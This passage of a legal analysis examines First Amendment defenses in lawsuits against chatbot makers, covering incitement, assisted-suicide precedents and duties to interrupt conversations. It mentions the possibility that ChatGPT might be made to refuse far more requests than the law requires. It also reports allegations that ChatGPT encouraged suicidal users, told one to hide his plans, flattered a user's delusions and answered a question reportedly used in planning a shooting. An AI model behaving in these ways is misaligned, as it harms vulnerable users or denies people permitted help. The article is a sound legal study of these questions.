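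Hawley's wording would also have covered far more than chatbots. A critic quoted by Digital Scholarship objected that it applied to any claim involving the "use or provision" of generative AI, which companies are building into almost everything. A website might have lost its immunity for a user's post because it offered an AI writing tool, even if the tool had nothing to do with the harm. A narrower amendment could remove immunity only for text or images that the defendant's own model generated, and keep it for users' posts.

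## Does free speech protect what a chatbot says?

The First Amendment limits what the government may do, but it can also apply to a suit between a family and a company. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court held that a damages award can violate it, because a court that orders one person to pay another is applying state law. An Alabama jury had awarded a city official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained errors. The Court reasoned that fear of such awards could deter critics more than fear of prosecution.

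How much protection speech gets depends partly on its subject. In Snyder v. Phelps (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against a marine's father, who had won damages from a church for picketing his son's funeral. The church's signs dealt with public issues, and the Court noted that speech on purely private matters often gets less protection. ChatGPT's messages to Adam Raine about his own death concerned a highly private matter, which helps his parents' case.

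OpenAI has better precedents against strict liability. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that states can't make publishers pay for defamatory falsehoods without proof of fault. OpenAI could argue by analogy that the Constitution forbids strict liability for ChatGPT's words, even if it allows a negligence claim. That gives the families another reason to protect their negligence claims.

### Is the output speech, and whose?

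In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the Florida suit over a 14-year-old's death, the chatbot's maker argued that the output was its own speech and that its users had a right to receive it. The boy's mother argued that the output wasn't protected speech. These arguments depend on different facts, and a court could accept one of the company's and reject the other.

In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer finds it hard to think of anything more expressive than words written to answer a person's questions. The defendants had compared their chatbots to computer-generated characters in video games, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says people who picture a chatbot as a thinking robot overlook that its output can reflect the expressive choices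 of both its makers and its users.

OpenAI made many such choices, and its Model Spec is the best evidence of them. But in that document OpenAI instructed the model not to encourage self-harm. To claim ChatGPT's alleged encouragement as its own expression, OpenAI would have to seek constitutional protection for messages that broke its own rules. It would also have trouble making this claim alongside a Section 230 defense, which requires the words to come from someone else. A defendant may plead inconsistent defenses, but a judge who accepted one would have a good reason to reject the other.

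The argument about users avoids both difficulties because it doesn't depend on whether the speaker has rights. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it didn't have to decide whether foreign publishers had any. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from a technology policy group, lists Maoist propaganda among the disturbing speech the Court has considered. It urges AI companies to take the deaths extremely seriously but argues that judges can recognize a tragedy without abandoning the First Amendment.

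Character Technologies made this argument mainly against the changes to its chatbots that the mother wanted a court to order. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports the company's claim that her "sweeping relief" would violate the rights of millions of users. The argument has less force against damages for a particular conversation. If OpenAI had to pay damages because ChatGPT urged a suicidal teenager to hide his plans, hardly any adult who uses it for work or companionship would lose something he wanted. But OpenAI might respond by making ChatGPT refuse far more requests than the law required.

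Some argue that chatbot output isn't speech because no person means it. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument in an amicus brief, which is filed by someone who isn't a party to the case. The clinic argued that the First Amendment shouldn't protect text that no human wrote, just as copyright law doesn't.

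The comparison with copyright is weak because copyright and the First Amendment have different purposes. Nobody can copyright a fact, but the First Amendment protects people who publish facts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which joined EFF's brief, also warns that if output had no First Amendment protection, the government could forbid chatbots to recognize more than two genders. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, concludes that treating output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers AI may give.

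Branum's objection seems right, and it counts against a general ruling that chatbot output isn't speech. But the families don't need such a ruling. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that calling something speech doesn't settle whether the Constitution protects it. Threats and incitement, for example, are speech that the Constitution doesn't protect.

### What the judge decided in Garcia

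In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case against Character Technologies on free-speech grounds. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report carried by the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. But she ruled that the company could still defend itself by asserting its users' First Amendment right to receive the output.

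She objected to the quality of the defendants' argument. They had listed other media that the First Amendment protects but hadn't explained how a chatbot resembled them in the ways that mattered. She wrote that they had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

People on both sides have made the ruling sound more definite than it was. Courthouse News reported that Conway said large language models "are not speech", and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the mother, announced that the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway decided neither point. She only declined to hold that output is speech, based on the arguments and allegations before her. Branum called the decision a "punt". Even *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a critical article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says only that Conway's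 answer "might be no".

The ruling also seems inconsistent, because users can have a First Amendment right to receive the output only if it is speech in some sense. Bambauer points out that Conway called the output "expressions" when she limited the product claims to defects in the app. Bambauer agrees with that limit because claims about missing age checks largely avoid First Amendment problems.

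The defendants could have raised the defense again once there was evidence about how the chatbots worked, which TLPC had argued was needed to decide the question. FIRE, the free-speech group, wanted an appeals court to decide it sooner. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called AI "an integral and pervasive tool" for communication and said the issue had profound implications for free speech. Conway refused to allow the early appeal, and because the case has settled, no higher court will review her reasoning.

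### The song and magazine cases

If Schulman treats ChatGPT's output as speech, OpenAI will probably argue that the families must prove incitement. The test for incitement comes from Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. Under Brandenburg, a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. General approval of violence or carelessness about how an audience might react isn't enough.

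Character Technologies told Judge Conway that courts had "consistently" dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech under the First Amendment, including claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* also says that a large body of precedent supports this argument.

McCollum v. CBS (1988), the California suit over Ozzy Osbourne's music, matters most because it binds Schulman. The parents of John McCollum, 19, blamed his suicide on lyrics that they said encouraged it. The trial judge dismissed their suit on the pleadings, and the appellate court agreed. It held that the parents had to show that the music was both intended and likely to bring about imminent suicide. It added that reasonable listeners don't take song lyrics as literal commands.

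Herceg v. Hustler (1987) concerned a 14-year-old who died imitating a dangerous practice described in a magazine article that repeatedly warned readers not to try it. A Texas jury found the magazine liable, but a federal appeals court reversed because the article did not incite anyone to do it. The judges noted that the law of incitement grew out of concern about crowds and fits a solitary reader awkwardly. A chatbot user is usually alone too, but a chatbot can respond to the user, which the magazine couldn't do.

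If Brandenburg applied in full, most of the families would lose, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended any of the deaths. TLPC uses the lack of human intent to argue that the output isn't speech, but OpenAI could use it to argue that the output can't be incitement. It would be odd if a company could avoid liability just because a machine generated words that would be incitement if a person said them.

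### Helping a suicide and encouraging one

The families can point out that courts don't use the incitement test for all dangerous speech. In Rice v. Paladin (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed closely. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't bar a claim that the publisher had aided the murders. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book and knew they would. OpenAI has conceded nothing similar. Rice also involved aiding a crime, and suicide isn't a crime in California.

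State v. Melchert-Dinkel (2014) is a closer case. A Minnesota nurse posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves, sometimes proposing false suicide pacts. Two of them died. Prosecutors charged him under a statute against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting a suicide. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck out the words "advises" and "encourages" because they could cover people who merely expressed support for suicide. It kept "assists", which it read as including speech that gives a particular person what they need to end their life.

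The Minnesota court also concluded that the exception for inciting imminent lawless action couldn't cover suicide, because suicide was no longer illegal in the state. That makes it harder to use the Brandenburg incitement test as the only test, because no one could then be held liable for urging a suicide, whatever they intended.

The distinction between assisting and encouraging suicide would help the Raines more than the Shamblins, whose complaint quotes encouragement but no instructions. Minnesota's decision concerned a criminal statute and isn't binding in California, but it weakens Franks's argument that some states already criminalize telling someone to commit suicide, because such laws may be partly unconstitutional. California's assisted-suicide statute also contains the words "advises" and "encourages".

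The Shamblins' best precedent is the Massachusetts case of Michelle Carter, who at 17 sent her boyfriend many messages urging him to kill himself. When he abandoned his attempt partway through, she told him by phone to resume it, and he died. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter. In 2019 the state's highest court upheld the conviction, ruling that the First Amendment did not protect her words because they were part of the crime itself. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. The conviction required proof of recklessness, which is more than ordinary carelessness but less than an intention to kill.

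Carter knew that her boyfriend was in immediate danger and had power over him that a stranger would lack. The Shamblins allege that, over months, ChatGPT gained a similar influence over their son. But Carter was a person who understood what she was doing. To establish recklessness at OpenAI, the Shamblins would have to show that people there knew the model encouraged suicidal users and kept it available anyway.

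### More like a song or a person?

The law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that emotional manipulation distinguishes chatbots from other speech. "Most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative," he told Bloomberg Government. *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide, and Volokh doesn't think a jury should decide whether Shakespeare was unreasonable to do so. He notes that only a tiny fraction of an audience acts on such a work. If writers were liable for what their most vulnerable readers did, they would have to avoid many subjects.

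That is a good reason to protect novelists and songwriters, and it would apply to ChatGPT if someone asked it for a tragedy about two lovers. It is much less convincing for a message to a user who has just said he plans to die that night. Shakespeare couldn't know who would read the play or in what condition, whereas OpenAI's model generated each reply using what that user had already told it.

*McCollum* supports this distinction. The parents had relied on *Weirum*, the case about the radio station whose contest led to a fatal crash. The appellate court rejected the comparison because Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier, with no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners or live urging of them to act. That reasoning helps the Shamblins, who allege exactly this kind of interaction. In *Weirum*, the California Supreme Court had also rejected the station's free-speech defense,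 reasoning that the First Amendment doesn't excuse a physical injury merely because words caused it.

The comparison with a person also has limits, because a friend who gives bad advice usually has only one conversation to think about. Volokh's point about scale still applies to a service that answers hundreds of millions of people, since a rule written for one terrible conversation will affect ordinary ones. But the families could limit their claim to replies that encouraged or assisted suicide after the user had disclosed a plan. That limit would not affect songs, novels or general discussions of suicide.

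The delusion cases raise a harder free-speech problem. Allan Brooks alleges that ChatGPT should have challenged his belief in a revolutionary formula. A mathematician could have told him the formula was wrong, but a judge would be reluctant to rule that a company must make its chatbot disagree with a user who believes God has given him a mission. Speech also doesn't lose protection just because it is false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors, although states can still impose liability for some false statements that cause harm. Brooks would be safer challenging how OpenAI trained the model than claiming that ChatGPT had a duty to correct his beliefs.

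### Are training choices expression?

OpenAI could answer that training a model is itself expressive, like editing a newspaper. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they decide which posts to remove or promote under their own standards. The majority left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a concurring opinion that it might be different if an algorithm only shows people whatever it predicts they will like. Conway relied on that suggestion in Garcia.

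Bambauer disagrees with this reasoning, arguing that a superhero film is still speech even if Disney makes it purely to give audiences what they want. The example is persuasive about the finished film but less helpful on whether every business decision behind it deserves the same protection, and Brooks is attacking that kind of decision.

Under Barrett's distinction, the families' best-documented evidence of a deliberate choice may be the evidence that OpenAI can most easily defend as expression. That evidence is the instruction to stay in conversations about suicide, which is among the company's most expressive choices because people at OpenAI wrote it to reflect a view that users in distress should have space to feel heard. The thumbs-up signal that allegedly made GPT-4o sycophantic is among the least expressive, since it rewarded whatever users liked.

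Courts still disagree about whether algorithms are protected speech. In 2026 a federal judge in California again refused to block a state law that requires parental consent before social media companies show children algorithmic feeds. The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms that show "interesting" content aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In September 2025 a federal appeals court had left most of the law in force, reasoning that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works.

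By contrast, the New York appellate court that protected Meta under Section 230 in Patterson said that the First Amendment would protect the company's recommendations too. In Anderson, a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression and therefore denied it Section 230 immunity. That court didn't decide whether the First Amendment protected the recommendations.

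The California social media rulings from 2023 are more useful to the families. Judge Kuhl held that the First Amendment didn't bar the negligence claim, because the features could have harmed the children whatever content they saw. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that the First Amendment protected the timing of the platforms' own notifications but didn't bar the claims over missing age checks and parental controls. The families can easily apply this reasoning to a missing parental control. Applying it to sycophancy is harder, because sycophancy harms a user only through what the chatbot writes.

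### Can a duty to interrupt be content-neutral?

A law is content-neutral if it applies regardless of what anyone says, like a limit on the volume of a concert. Such a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Laws that depend on the subject or viewpoint of speech usually face strict scrutiny, a test most laws fail. It requires the government to show that it has chosen a narrow way to serve a compelling interest.

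A duty to interrupt long conversations could be content-neutral. The one-hour default for children in Adam's Law, for example, applies regardless of topic. A general time limit might also have cut short Zane Shamblin's last conversation and Brooks's long days on ChatGPT. But a limit strict enough to protect them would interrupt many adults who were working or enjoying themselves, so a court might find that it burdened too much speech.

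A duty to interrupt whenever a user mentions suicide depends on the subject of the conversation. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a rule whose wording singles out a subject isn't content-neutral, even if its motive is good. That holding weakens any argument by the families that the duty is meant to prevent deaths and not to suppress ideas, and it leaves the automatic termination order the Raines want vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

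| Proposed duty | What triggers it | Free-speech difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Check users' ages | Opening an account | Fairly small |
| Limit session length | Time | Moderate, because it interrupts harmless conversations |
| End every conversation about suicide methods | Subject | Serious |
| Withhold information about methods from someone who has disclosed suicidal plans | Subject and the user's disclosure | Smaller, because it resembles a ban on assisting suicide |
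| Challenge a user's delusions | The truth of the user's beliefs | Serious |
| Warn that safeguards weaken in long chats | Use of the product | Fairly small if the warning is factual |

The duty to withhold information about methods has the best chance of surviving strict scrutiny. The Minnesota court accepted that preserving life is a compelling interest, and it upheld a ban on assisting suicide partly because assistance is directed at a particular person. A duty not to encourage a suicidal user to die would be nearly as narrow. The Massachusetts decision supports that duty, but it would conflict with the Minnesota court's decision to strike down the ban on encouragement.

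Age checks became easier to defend in 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on websites with sexual material that is harmful to minors. That law restricted material that children have no constitutional right to see, whereas most of what teenagers ask ChatGPT is harmless. A court might therefore accept an age check that switched on stronger safeguards for minors but reject one that excluded minors.

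The First Amendment also limits required warnings, because they force a company to speak. Courts generally allow the government to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product. A notice that safeguards can weaken in long conversations would be much easier to defend than a notice that ChatGPT causes psychosis, because OpenAI has already admitted the first and research has not established the second.

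### The Florida State University suits

The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University test the speech defense on different facts, because the victims never used ChatGPT. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in the Northern District of Florida on May 10, 2026. Her complaint alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder.

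Law360's summary of OpenAI's September motion to dismiss doesn't mention free speech. But a widow, apparently Joshi, has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, Law360 reports.

OpenAI's defense looks strong for the question about the student union alone. Students have ordinary reasons to ask when a building is busy, and anyone could find the answer by visiting. *Rice* allowed liability for instructions that a publisher intended criminals to use, which are very different from a truthful answer to an ordinary question. If the full chats show that Ikner revealed a plan and ChatGPT helped him refine it, the case would be more like *Rice*, though Joshi would still need evidence of what OpenAI knew or intended.

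Joshi also says OpenAI should have built a safeguard that would alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm. Free speech is a weaker defense to that claim. States already require doctors to report gunshot wounds, and a similar alert wouldn't change ChatGPT's answers, although it might make users more guarded about what they typed. Federal courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, so if the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty to prevent the shooting, the court may never rule on the First Amendment defense.
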